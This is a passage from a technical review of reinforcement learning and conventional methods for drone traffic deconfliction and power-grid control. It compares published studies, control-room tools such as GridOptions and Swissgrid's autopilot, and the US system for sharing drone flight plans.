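| Safety reward | −0.5 if less than a minute remains before the collision | −0.25 per intrusion at every step | −1 for coming within 100 m; up to −0.1 per step between 100 and 500 m |
| Efficiency reward | Penalties for energy use, a bonus for progress | None | Small penalties for time and speed changes, +0.1 for arriving |
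| RL method | Double DQN, a variant of DQN | SAC | PPO |

The number of neighbours a drone has changes during a flight, but an ordinary neural network needs inputs of a fixed size. Groot and colleagues solve this by including only three neighbours in the input. Sharifi and colleagues use attention, a network component that gives each neighbour a weight and combines them all into a summary of fixed length.

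The reward sets how much delay a drone should accept for extra distance. In the Dallas study, the reward subtracts 0.0001 for each 3-second step and 0.05 for each step spent 300 m from another drone. One step at that distance is therefore penalized as much as 500 steps, or 25 minutes, of delay. This is a heavy penalty for flights that take less than ten minutes, so the policy would very likely slow traffic down.

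NASA's reward has an odd feature. At the end of a run the program earns

$$R_T = 0.75 - 0.5\,\lambda - 0.001\,\Delta E$$

where $\Delta E$ is the extra energy used and $\lambda$ is 1 if less than a minute remained before the collision, and otherwise 0. The report's summary mentions the distance between the drones as the safety measure, but this formula uses a deadline instead. It also has no separate penalty for a collision, which costs the same 0.5 as a late solution.

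Designers also have to choose which drones share a policy. In the Dallas study, all ten drones of a company use the same policy and pool their experience, which speeds up learning. The two companies train separately, since real competitors would probably keep their software private. But each company's drones are part of the other's training environment. When company B updates its policy, the same action by A may lead to a different result, so the transition probabilities that A is trying to learn keep changing.

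Training the two policies together can still work. Rewards settled after about 1,200 of the 2,500 training episodes, which suggests that the policies had adapted to each other. This doesn't show that either would work with a third company's drones.

### How learned policies compare with simple methods

The NASA framework provides the least evidence here, because Yarramreddy and colleagues built it mainly to connect an RL program to NASA's simulator. They trained the policy on 150 two-drone conflicts and tested it on 100 others. Each drone started 4,000 m from the point of conflict, or 200 seconds away at 20 m/s. The share of resolved conflicts rose quickly, and the program learned to act earlier and at greater distances. In one run, the drone turned 35° left, then 57° right, then 22° left, which returned it to its original heading. But training had not settled after 50 rounds. The researchers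 also did not compare the policy with a non-learned method, and MVP could also handle a two-drone conflict, so the results don't show any benefit from learning.

Sharifi and colleagues did compare their policies with hand-written rules, which they had improved to make a fair opponent. Company A had faster drones with a longer sensing range. These are averages from the test episodes:

| Company A | Company B | Near-collisions per episode | Flight time, A and B (minutes) |
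|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules | 0.77 | 5.9 and 7.1 |
| RL | RL | 0.22 | 7.2 and 8.9 |
| RL | Rules | 0.006 | 6.6 and 7.6 |

A near-collision here means two drones coming within 100 m of each other. Two RL policies had about one near-collision for every 90 flights, compared with one for every 26 under the rules. Neither rate would be acceptable in service, but the test was deliberately severe. All 20 drones in each episode set off within 50 seconds of each other and had to pass through two merging points and a crossing, with no strategic deconfliction to spread them out.

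The extra safety came with flights that were 23% to 25% longer. Sharifi and colleagues call the pair of RL policies more efficient than the rules, but they are judging by reward, which includes the safety penalties. On flight time alone, the rules did better. (Both pairings also left the company with weaker drones at a disadvantage.)

The safest combination was one company using an RL policy and the other using fixed rules, including when both had the same drones. An RL policy may learn to avoid drones that follow fixed rules more easily than drones whose policy is still learning. If so, a mixed airspace could be safer than one in which every company trains its own policy, although a single simulated suburb is weak evidence for that.

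Groot and colleagues studied how the comparison changes with traffic. Their baseline was a version of MVP, and both methods had to keep drones 50 m apart horizontally while the drones changed height.

| Drones per square nautical mile | Intrusions per 1,000 height changes, geometric method | Same, RL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.64 | 4.97 | +87.5% |
| 50 | 2.77 | 5.17 | +86.3% |
| 100 | 7.73 | 6.40 | −17.3% |
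| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 | −2.5% |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 | +12.3% |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 | −29.9% |

RL did much worse in light traffic and clearly better in the densest traffic, with an uneven trend in between. Part of the problem in light traffic is that intrusions are rare, so the program has few to learn from. Groot and colleagues therefore trained another policy at an unrealistic density of 2,000 drones per square nautical mile and tested it in ordinary traffic. This policy had fewer intrusions than both other methods at nearly every density, and roughly matched the geometric method in the lightest traffic. The result suggests that training conditions can matter as much as the choice to use a learned policy.

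The set-up probably worsened the geometric method's results somewhat. Cruising drones never moved out of the way, so MVP lost the benefit of both drones avoiding each other. The RL controller had the same restriction but was trained under it.

### Bad position data and crowded landings

These comparisons assume accurate positions for each drone and its neighbours, but satellite navigation has errors. If the 20 m offset in the worked example were really 10 m, a drone that moved 30 m sideways would pass at 40 m, inside the limit. *Autonomous Separation in U-Space* compared geometric methods under such errors and found that MVP coped better than the alternatives, so it is a reasonable baseline for learned controllers.

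RL did beat MVP in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and TU Delft. The researchers trained one policy with random errors in the observed positions and another without them. Both had consistently fewer losses of separation than MVP when positions were uncertain. The two policies were about equally safe, so training with errors can't be the main reason for their advantage. Both tended to change speed and stay on course.

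A later study from the same institutions, *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues, 2026), had a less favourable result. A single program on the ground controlled ten drones that approached a landing site from different directions and had to merge into one line. Every 50 seconds, the program could change each drone's heading by up to 25° and its speed by up to half a knot. The program received a reward of −1 for each step with an intrusion, plus a smaller penalty when drones pointed away from the merging point.

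Under the basic autopilot, which flew each drone straight to the merging point, drones lost separation in an average of at least 20 time steps per episode. A policy trained with SAC did far better. One trained with PPO failed, keeping the drones in a holding pattern, although PPO was the method that worked in Dallas.

Vlaskin and colleagues then ran 10,000 episodes with a separation limit of about 139 m, half the distance used in training. Both the SAC policy and MVP averaged zero intrusions. Episodes with the SAC policy were 25% shorter, because it tended to speed drones up where MVP slowed them down. But the SAC policy had 0.015% more outliers with intrusions, and the researchers conclude that MVP is marginally safer. If that percentage is a share of all episodes, it amounts to one or two, too few to rank the methods with much confidence.

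The two methods also didn't run under quite the same conditions. MVP ran on each drone and could act every 10 seconds, while the RL program had a longer interval to allow for communication with the ground. At 30 m/s, drones closing head-on cover 1,500 m between two of its decisions. Vlaskin and colleagues suggest the longer interval as one possible cause of the extra intrusions, and a reward that combines safety and efficiency as another. Their network also has a fixed size, so it works only with ten drones.

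### Negotiating before take-off

Strategic deconfliction leaves much more time. In U-space, an operator submits a flight plan with a requested launch window, and an airspace manager approves it if it doesn't conflict with plans already accepted. In dense simulated traffic, the manager accepted 41.5% of plans when it considered them in order of arrival and 49.8% when it considered them in batches. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based multi-agent negotiation framework for conflict-free U-Space scenarios*, Liu, Ramos Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used RL to give the rejected plans another chance at approval.

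The process has three steps:

1. The manager's software searches for conflict-free launch times up to 50 minutes before or after the requested window. It combines them into as many as ten alternative schedules.
2. Four operators bid for the schedule they prefer. Each has 100 tokens, and there are up to 30 rounds of sealed bids.
3. The winner's schedule applies to everyone, and only the winner pays.

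Each operator has its own PPO policy, which chooses a schedule and how many tokens to bid for it. The policy observes the operator's remaining tokens, how many of the operator's flights each schedule would allow, and earlier bids. All four policies earn a reward when the final schedule places many flights, but their rewards weigh winning and spending differently. A policy with no penalty for spending tokens won 51 of the 100 test auctions, while one that was penalized for spending won five.

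Every rejected flight got a new slot in nearly all of the test auctions, and 90% did in the worst one. The search seems to explain most of this result, because it found free slots by allowing flights to move further in time. The first schedule on the list always placed the most flights, and three of the four policies chose it about 99% of the time. A manager who always picked the first schedule should therefore have placed about as many flights without any learning. Liu and colleagues didn't test that rule or a simple bidding rule.

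Still, the design has a safety advantage over RL in flight, because the policies can choose only among schedules that the search has already found to be conflict-free. A badly trained bidder can waste tokens or delay someone's delivery, but its choice can't make two flight plans conflict.

### ACAS X: a solved table

ACAS X, which advises pilots on airliners, is a well-developed alternative to RL for collision avoidance, the last layer. ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, can call for turns as well as climbs and descents, and ACAS sXu is for small drones. A drone's autopilot can carry out the manoeuvre without waiting for a pilot.

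Like the RL systems, ACAS X starts from a Markov decision process. Engineers divide possible encounters into a grid of states, defined by quantities such as distance, speed and time left. Because the other aircraft may turn or change speed, they specify the probability of each next state for every state and action. They also assign a very large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to disturbing the flight.

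A computer then works backwards. At the moment of closest approach, it is clear which states are near-collisions. For each state one second earlier, the computer averages over everything that could happen next and records the expected cost of every action. It repeats this for two seconds earlier, then three, and so on. This is a form of the Bellman equation, with costs in place of rewards:

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

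where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $C$ is the immediate cost. Suppose a near-collision costs 1,000 and a manoeuvre costs 1. If flying on carries a 0.2% risk and manoeuvring reduces it to 0.05%, the expected costs are 2 and 1.5, so the drone should manoeuvre. If flying on carries only a 0.1% risk, its cost is 1, and the drone should wait.

The aircraft carries the results in a table that doesn't change in flight. Its sensors don't measure the state exactly, so the system gives each possible state a probability $b(s)$ and chooses the action with the lowest average penalty, $\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$.

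ACAS X and RL both use states and actions, and both value an action by its long-run consequences. NASA's DQN program estimates the same kind of quantity $Q$ as ACAS X, using rewards instead of costs. ACAS X counts as dynamic programming and not RL because engineers supply the probabilities $p$, which the computer uses to average over every possible next state. An RL program of the kind NASA used never works with $p$ and learns this average only from the next states it observes.

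A solved table can go wrong if its model, penalties, state grid or handling of sensor uncertainty is poor. An RL policy depends on a model too, because it is trained in a simulator, and it may also be wrong about situations that were rare in training.

The weakness of a table is its size. Seven quantities with 20 values each make 1.28 billion combinations. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, a concept paper, says this makes such tables hard to install on aircraft. One remedy is to train a neural network to imitate the table. That makes ACAS Xu a learned controller, but the training is supervised learning, because the table supplies the right answers. The network only approximates those answers, so researchers have put much work into verifying it. The concept paper proposes dropping the table and learning the policy directly from simulation with deep RL.

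## What already runs in grid control rooms?

There is no clear public case of an RL policy sending commands directly to transmission grid equipment in everyday service, although control rooms have added a good deal of new software in recent years, much of it called AI. The closest is a voltage controller in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, but its published results come from simulated actions. The most autonomous tool belongs to the Swiss TSO, Swissgrid, which describes forecasting and cost optimisation and does not mention RL.

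| System | Uses RL? | Advises or acts? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage controller, Jiangsu | Yes | Computes settings; no published evidence that power plants followed them automatically | Prototype in a control centre from 2019 |
| GridOptions, Netherlands | No | Advises | In use for nine substations |
| Optimizer Autopilot, Switzerland | None named | Acts | In service since 2025 |
| Switching assistant built on PowSyBl, Germany | Yes | Advises | Prototype on a test network, 2026 |
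| Guangqing, Hangzhou | None named | Advises | In service, 2026 |
| Lingxi, Shenzhen | None named | Mostly advises; also filters alarms | In service since 2025 |

### The Jiangsu voltage controller

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes an RL program that engineers installed in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in November 2019. Every five minutes, the program received a snapshot of the grid from the energy management system, the control room's main software for collecting measurements and estimating the state of the network. A policy trained with SAC then took less than 20 milliseconds to choose voltage targets for five power plants around the city of Zhangjiagang, an area with 45 substations and about 100 lines. The aim was to keep every voltage between 97% and 107% of nominal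 and every line within its limit, while cutting the energy lost in the lines by at least 0.5%.

The reward had four cases. Write $\Delta L$ for the relative change in losses, $O$ for the total overload and $U$ for the total voltage violation:

$$r = \begin{cases} -O/10 - U/100 & \text{if any limit is broken} \\ 50 - 1000\,\Delta L & \text{if losses fall} \\ -100 & \text{if losses rise by 2\% or more} \\ -1 - 50\,\Delta L & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

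A secure grid with 3.6% lower losses therefore earns 50 + 36 = 86. As published, the formula oddly gives almost no penalty for one voltage slightly outside its band, but a penalty of 100 for a fully secure grid with 2% higher losses. This doesn't matter as long as the policy can find settings that are both secure and efficient, which it nearly always did. If it had to choose between the two, the small violation would earn the higher reward.

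Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The program found valid settings for 99.41% of them, leaving about 43 failures, and reduced losses by 3.64% on average. It completely fixed the voltage violations in 1,014 of the 1,019 snapshots that had them and improved the other five.

These are good numbers, with some caveats. The comparison is with the losses before the program acted, not with what an optimisation program could have achieved on the same snapshot. It is also unclear how many of the snapshots were new to the policy. The team made extra copies of the data and shuffled them before splitting off a test set, so many test snapshots probably had a copy in the training set. The policy also kept changing, because the team ran three training processes side by side and updated them twice a week.

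Diao and colleagues don't report that the power plants carried out the program's settings. A power-flow calculation verified each action, and they describe their evidence as numerical simulations in a real-time operational environment. They mention a separate pilot, then under way, that would use RL in closed loop to switch capacitors and reactors in one small zone. The program ran on live data in a real control centre, but the gains were calculated by simulating how the grid would have responded.

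Members of the same team soon questioned whether the task needed RL at all. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, took 10,433 snapshots from Jiangsu, all with a voltage or line problem, and noticed that their SAC policy learned mostly from the last, successful step of each run. So they tried leaving out everything else. They let a program choose random voltage targets in the simulator, kept about 20,000 choices that had solved the problem, and trained a network to imitate them. This is supervised learning. On 1,000 test snapshots the methods compared as follows:

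| Method | Unsolved cases | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings, up to 1,000 attempts | 13 | 11.98 |
| SAC, choosing with some randomness | 16 | 2.91 |
| SAC, always using its average choice | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation of successful random choices | 21 | 1 |

The one-case difference between the last two rows is negligible, but the imitation network needed much less training than RL and no reward design. Random guessing left the fewest cases unsolved, but it needed about twelve attempts per case, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The two methods probably tied because one good setting usually solves the whole problem. RL is worth the extra training and reward design when an action now affects what is possible hours later, but this version of voltage control treats every snapshot separately.

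### Later work in China

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a prototype in a provincial control centre in East China that used SAC, a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm. The prototype worked on top of the centre's existing automatic voltage control, a conventional layered system in which local regulators respond within seconds, zone controllers respond within minutes, and a top layer recalculates the targets every 15 minutes or more. France, Italy and China have all used such systems without RL. In tests, the prototype fixed every voltage violation in at most two rounds, and a version that also targeted losses reduced them by about 1%.

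A second policy in the same study changed the output of 150 generators to relieve overloaded lines. The researchers trained and tested it on 51,891 snapshots from January to July 2020. The policy brought five important transmission corridors below 90% of their limits in at most three rounds, with generator changes of no more than 5%.

According to the paper, a power-flow program checks the policy's actions before anyone implements them. This is sensible, but the case studies again used the control centre's own software as the simulator, and they don't show that generators followed the policy's commands. The paper also gives no results from the closed-loop pilot that Diao and colleagues had announced, so it is unclear what became of that pilot. The paper recommends updating the policy every day, which again raises the question of how long test results stay valid.

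Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021), some of them staff of State Grid's Zhejiang company, used RL further from live operation. Their programs adjust simulated planning scenarios until line flows stay within limits, both normally and after the loss of a component. This work is tedious for engineers, and a mistake in it can still be found before it affects the grid.

More recent Chinese announcements are mostly about large AI models. Xinhua's *China's Xiong'an New Area develops AI-based smart grid dispatching system*, for instance, does not specify the method the system uses.

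### GridOptions: optimisation that advises

GridOptions, a tool built for the control room of the Dutch TSO TenneT, does not use RL, although TenneT's researchers tried RL first. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained a policy on a single scenario of a 14-substation test grid. The policy then kept the simulated grid running for a week in 965 of 1,000 other scenarios. Two of the three researchers later helped build GridOptions.

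GridOptions recommends topology actions for the next day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain that it covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid, where new solar parks have changed the usual flows and lines are often congested. Nine substations in this area are controllable. The output is a set of strategies, each of which gives the layout of the grid for every time step of the day. The full method has five steps:

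1. **Screen the layouts.** A fast approximate calculation finds the line loadings for every permitted layout at every time step, with all equipment working and after each single loss.
2. **Keep the durable ones.** A filter discards layouts that break limits and prefers those that stay within limits for many hours in a row.
3. **Build strategies.** An algorithm strings layouts together into a plan for the day.
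4. **Select for variety.** The software groups similar plans and keeps the best of each group, which leaves 20 to 30.
5. **Check with full physics.** TenneT's standard power-flow program recalculates the selected plans, including N-1 security, and a dashboard shows the results to operators.

The first step is feasible because the team restricted the search. At most three substations can be split at once. Suppose each of the nine could be split in ten ways (an invented number). Without the restriction there would be $11^9$ layouts, or about 2.4 billion. With it there are

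$$1 + 9\cdot 10 + 36\cdot 10^2 + 84\cdot 10^3 = 87{,}691$$

The calculation uses distribution factors, like those in the earlier line-switching example, extended to cover busbar splitting. The software also discards any layout in which a single loss would cut off part of the grid.

The third step treats the day as a route-finding problem. Each possible layout at each hour is a point on a map, and moving to a layout in the next hour has a cost. If $\tau_t$ is the layout at time $t$, the cost of a whole day is

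$$C = \sum_t \sum_k w_k\, c_k(\tau_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

where $c_k$ measures one objective and $w_k$ is its weight. There are five objectives: low loading in normal operation, low loading after a loss, few switching times, few split substations, and small changes from one layout to the next. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route, then finds the cheapest day.

The best plan depends on the weights. For example, keeping one layout all day might incur a penalty of 6 for high loading and 0 for switching, while changing it in the morning might incur 1 for loading and 2 for switching. With equal weights, changing the layout has the lower total penalty, 3 instead of 6. If switching counts four times as much as loading, the total for changing it rises to 9, so keeping the layout is better. GridOptions runs the calculation with many random sets of weights and lets the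 operator choose among the resulting plans.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. On one example day, switching two substations in the morning relieved congestion during several hours. The strategies also outperformed the ones operators often consider. Viebahn and colleagues left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a separate article, so the 10% to 20% range is best read as a typical result on days when the tool helped, not a yearly average.

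The control room uses a reduced version of the five steps, because the full search took too long and operators couldn't absorb a new set of unfamiliar strategies every evening. TenneT runs the first four steps offline, on historical days, and agrees a shortlist with its operators. Each day, the software only checks that shortlist against the new forecast and displays the results. The list might change once a month. This is a strong design for safety because people have examined every option before it can appear on the screen. But if a useful layout isn't on the list, the software won't find it that day.

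Unlike the RL benchmarks, the tool includes N-1 security from the start. But making decisions for nine substations over an evening is easier than making them for a national grid in five minutes.

### Swissgrid's autopilot: software that acts

Swissgrid has gone further in automating decisions, though for a different task. When Swiss generation and consumption depart from the schedule, it has to buy control energy, which is extra or reduced output that suppliers keep available. The two main products are automatic frequency restoration reserve (aFRR), which follows a continuous signal much like the AGC described earlier, and manual frequency restoration reserve (mFRR), which starts when the TSO orders it. Traditionally, a person in the control room placed that order.

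Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that the software forecasts the coming imbalance and activates control energy in the most favourable market. It uses mFRR first and saves aFRR for critical situations. In an example with invented numbers, the software forecasts a shortage of 120 MW and has three offers: 80 MW at €100 per megawatt-hour, 60 MW at €130 and 50 MW at €180. It would take all of the first offer and 40 MW of the second, though the real choice also involves timing. Forecasting is the hard part, because aFRR has to cover the gap if an order is placed too late.

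An earlier version of Swissgrid's software for activating control energy only made recommendations, and operators hardly used it. Swissgrid then made it fully automatic and put it into operation between January and May 2025. It now activates control energy in closed loop, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

Swissgrid calls the tool AI, but its whole description fits a forecasting model followed by cost optimisation, without a policy trained by trial and error. The description includes no figures for savings, forecast errors or how often operators step in. Swissgrid says the tool is in productive operation but also calls it a successful "pilot application", so its exact status is somewhat unclear.

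Buying energy is a relatively low-risk task to automate. An unnecessary order wastes money and uses up reserve, but aFRR can correct much of the resulting imbalance within minutes, whereas a bad topology action can overload a line immediately. This may explain why the most autonomous new tool in a European control room buys energy rather than switching lines.

### What topology tools cannot yet do

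NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, wanted to know whether it could buy a tool that finds good topology actions automatically. With consultants and university researchers, it interviewed six vendors and nine transmission system operators (TSOs) and studied others from published material. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* found such tools partly developed and in operation at 13 TSOs in Europe, Asia and the United States. These tools are used only for decision support or testing. In most cases, a support team runs the software by hand and passes its advice to the operators.

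No product yet handles thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale. Stability here means whether generators stay in step in the seconds after a disturbance. Existing tools deal mainly with overloaded lines. They use the same kind of approximation as GridOptions, then check the answer with a full calculation. The approximation is usually within 1% to 2% of the full result, but the error can reach about 25%. On a network the size of Britain's, the full calculation takes about 18 times as long as the approximation.

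The review lists automated execution of 95% of topology actions among the best features on the market. But it also finds that these tools are not integrated with the systems that send commands to substations, so "execution" probably refers to steps inside the software rather than the operation of switches on the grid.

The savings are real but easy to overstate. NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2025) cites $100 million saved at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, with a tool from the vendor NewGrid. When NESO tried NewGrid's service in 2020–21, a single recommendation saved £425,000. For Britain, NESO estimates that choosing two or three topology actions at a time could save 1% to 3% of balancing costs, which were £2,506 million in 2023–24. The £75 million annual saving it gives is the top of that range, and the bottom is about £25 million. Some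 academic studies project cuts of up to 50% in congestion costs, but with long computing times and more simultaneous switching than a control room could carry out.

RL has a small role in grid control rooms. NESO reports that a handful of TSOs are at an early stage with machine learning, and that working practices for RL in particular are only beginning to develop. The attraction is again speed. NESO lists fragility when the network changes as one drawback of machine learning, and this is serious for RL because its actions would change the network. NESO plans to have a tool for overloaded lines by March 2028 and a complete one in 2036.

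### An RL assistant on a test network

One attempt to bring RL closer to operators is a tool that proposes topology actions after a component has failed. Jendrian (2026), a researcher at the Technical University of Munich who also works for Nodus Software, presented it in September 2026 at LF Energy Summit Europe, an open-source energy conference in Berlin. The tool is built on PowSyBl, an open-source package for grid analysis. Its policy observes voltages, line loadings, power fed in and drawn, and switch positions. It can split busbars, move connections between them, and connect or disconnect lines. A mask removes invalid switching actions before the policy chooses.

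The policy trains inside PowSyBl's security analysis, using the same N-1 calculation that an operator would run. This is closer to real procedure than the random outages in Grid2Op. The tool then shows its proposals on a map with line loadings and forecasts. But the network is SimBench, a public test case, and the conference programme names no TSO that uses the tool. It is a prototype for decision support, and a demonstration isn't enough to determine how often its advice would be wrong.

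### Language models at the desk

Assistants built on large AI models have reached control rooms faster than RL has, perhaps because they can be useful without choosing switching actions. Developers often train language models partly with RL to improve their answers, but that doesn't make these models RL grid controllers in the sense used here.

In Hangzhou, the local State Grid company uses an assistant called Guangqing. An operator types in a problem, such as a substation close to its limit on a hot day, and receives a load map, an analysis and a proposed way to shift the load. Staff issue the orders themselves and save at least half an hour compared with working out the plan by hand, according to the *Zhejiang Daily* report *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026). The company also credits Guangqing with an 18.2% increase in supply capability, but the report doesn't explain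 how this was measured.

Lingxi, a large model for grid dispatch in Shenzhen, completed a year of operation in September 2026. It filters alarms, checks switching orders in under a minute instead of half an hour, and suggests how to respond to risks. *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), reports that the number of signals on a dispatcher's screen fell from about 750 a day to fewer than 50. The article doesn't report how many important alarms were removed by mistake, which is needed to judge whether the filtering is safe. Lingxi also contributes to automatic restoration after faults on 10-kilovolt equipment, which now takes 1.5 minutes on average. It isn't clear whether the model selects the switching actions or only helps prepare the strategy.

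American work looks more cautious. The National Laboratory of the Rockies is developing a language-model assistant called eGridGPT and an alarm tool that runs on the utility's own computers. In *Control Room of the Future*, a presentation on the project, Choi (2026) lists the obstacles: confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training, utilities avoid cloud services for security reasons, and a model may meet extreme events that were absent from its training data. He also asks how an AI system would fit with the certification that human operators need. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools under its Genesis Mission to support operators in real time.

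### Lower voltages and batteries

There is little evidence that RL is in service in distribution networks, which carry power from substations to homes and businesses. These networks might seem a better starting point for RL because they contain many batteries, chargers and solar panels, and a mistake usually affects fewer people.

Several Chinese systems schedule equipment such as batteries and electric vehicles. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the country's virtual power plants, which coordinate many small loads, batteries and vehicles, could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026. At a charging station in Chengdu, cars can already sell electricity back to the grid, and the local company says AI will plan their charging within limits set by the owners. China Daily's *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026) describes a factory manager who typed in a request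 to put urgent orders first and charge the batteries when power was cheap, and got a schedule within seconds. Neither article mentions RL, and ordinary optimisation can produce schedules like these. Some commercial battery operators may well use RL, but they have little reason to publish their methods.

Published research is mostly simulation. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for RL in power systems, includes a task of reducing energy losses on a distribution network. With no control, about one voltage violation occurs every five steps. SAC, the method used in Jiangsu, had lower losses in every test episode than a version of PPO trained with explicit penalties for breaking limits. But SAC also had the highest rate of voltage violations of the four learned methods.

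## What already manages drone traffic?

In parts of the United States, delivery drones from competing companies already share airspace, and software resolves overlapping flight plans using a fixed rule, without a person approving each one. There appears to be no published live trial of an RL policy keeping drones apart in shared civil airspace, although researchers have flown small drones with RL policies in laboratories. Some of the sensors that detect other aircraft do use machine learning.

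### How American companies share flight plans

In 2023 the drone industry asked the FAA to put UTM into operation, and an evaluation with commercial flights began in North Texas. The evaluation relies on ASTM F3548, an industry standard for how UTM service providers exchange flight plans, according to *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper that the United States submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. A provider runs the planning and checking software for one or more drone operators. The delivery company Wing runs its own software, while its competitor Manna uses software from ANRA Technologies, according to Butterworth-Hayes in *Major step forward for UTM*.

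No central computer assigns routes. Each provider describes a flight as a series of four-dimensional "operation volumes", the term in NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4*. These are blocks of airspace with a start time and an end time. Suppose volume $i$ covers ground area $A_i$, heights from $z_i^{\min}$ to $z_i^{\max}$, and times from $t_i^{\text{start}}$ to $t_i^{\text{end}}$. Volumes $i$ and $j$ conflict if all three of these conditions hold:

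$$A_i \cap A_j \neq \varnothing$$

$$\max(z_i^{\min}, z_j^{\min}) < \min(z_i^{\max}, z_j^{\max})$$

$$\max(t_i^{\text{start}}, t_j^{\text{start}}) < \min(t_i^{\text{end}}, t_j^{\text{end}})$$

In an invented example, drone A has reserved the air above a road junction between 60 and 90 m, from 14:03:00 to 14:04:30. Drone B wants to cross the same junction between 70 and 100 m, from 14:04:00 to 14:05:00. The volumes overlap by 20 m and 30 seconds, so they conflict. B's software can resolve this by delaying the flight by 30 seconds or by raising its volume by 20 m, to between 90 and 120 m, which just fits under the 400-foot (122 m) ceiling for these flights.

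The exchange between providers has four steps:

1. The provider's software consults a shared index, the Discovery and Synchronization Service, to find out which other providers have flights nearby at that time.
2. It requests the details of those flights directly from their providers.
3. It compares the volumes and changes its own plan if there is a conflict.
4. It registers the plan. The index first checks that the provider has obtained all the relevant data from the others, a function that Amsterdam Drone Week describes for InterUSS, a shared software platform for such exchanges.

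Without the last check, two providers could unknowingly plan flights through the same gap at the same moment. The whole process is closed-loop control without RL, and it is in commercial use.

Before a provider can join, an automated test suite checks that its software follows the standard, and the FAA reviews how well the service reduces the risk of collision. The FAA says this review is not a certification. A successful provider gets a letter of acceptance, and operators can cite its service as a safety measure when they apply to fly beyond the pilot's sight. Zipline and Wing received the first letters in July 2024, followed by DroneUp and ANRA in October. By June 2025, twelve providers had signed the data-sharing agreement, and flights using the accepted services had spread from Texas to Arkansas, New York, North Carolina and Utah.

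The best-documented case is in the suburbs of Dallas, where Wing and another delivery company, Flytrex, have shared airspace since May 2025. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, reports about 8,000 deliveries in two overlapping areas in January and February 2026. In one of them, a Wing site is only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Flytrex says the system resolved every conflict between flight plans and there were no airspace conflicts.

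This is good evidence that competitors can coordinate thousands of flights automatically. It is weaker evidence about collisions, because the figures come from Flytrex and the report doesn't define an airspace conflict. If the term means overlapping flight plans, zero conflicts mostly means that the software worked as designed. The sample is also small for a safety claim. Even if conflicts occurred once in every 2,700 flights, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 8,000.

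Conformance monitoring checks whether a drone is staying inside its planned volumes. The United States' ICAO paper of September 2025 still listed it among the services to add. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* describes an earlier field test that included such monitoring but found gaps in how companies implemented the standard. These included gaps in checking how well drones keep to their plans across many flights, and in what other providers should do when one provider's system is unavailable.

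### One delivery, from order to landing

Suppose a customer near Dallas orders lunch by drone. Companies differ in the details and publish little about their software, so some entries below are likely but not confirmed.

| Step | Who or what decides | Fixed or learned? |
|---|---|---|
| The order becomes a flight plan | The operator's planning software | Unpublished; may include learned forecasts |
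| The plan is compared with other companies' plans | The service provider's software | Fixed: the overlap test |
| The plan overlaps with another | Software picks a new time or route | Fixed test; the search for alternatives is unpublished |
| The drone takes off and follows its route | Autopilot, with the operator responsible | Probably fixed |
| A crewed aircraft comes near | Staff at the operator's centre, or software on the drone | Avoidance probably fixed; detection sometimes learned |
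| Another company's drone leaves its plan | Each operator, under its own procedures | No shared rule for in-flight avoidance |
| The drone delivers the package and lands | Autopilot, perhaps with a camera check of the site | The camera software may be learned |

None of these steps is known to use RL. RL would most likely be used in the search for a new route, where a poor choice would cause a delay but the overlap test would still detect a conflict. The simulated U-space auction of launch slots described earlier has a similar safeguard.

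The in-flight steps rely much more on people and sensors. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that most approvals to fly beyond the pilot's sight depend on ADS-B, a radio signal that aircraft use to broadcast their GPS position. At one company, staff in an operations centre watch for nearby aircraft and direct the drones away from them. Another company's drones detect aircraft by ADS-B or sound and move away automatically.

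Sound is useful for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position, such as gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters. In *Evaluation of PANCAS and TASA in Support of UAS Operations*, Klang (2024) tested two acoustic detectors in California for the FAA, one on the ground and one on a drone. The ground detector used machine learning to classify sounds, but not to choose manoeuvres. Klang concluded that either detector could replace people watching the sky. His employer makes both, so an independent test would be more convincing.

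Detectors of this kind have a numerical target, the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near-collision with the system})}{P(\text{near-collision without it})}$$

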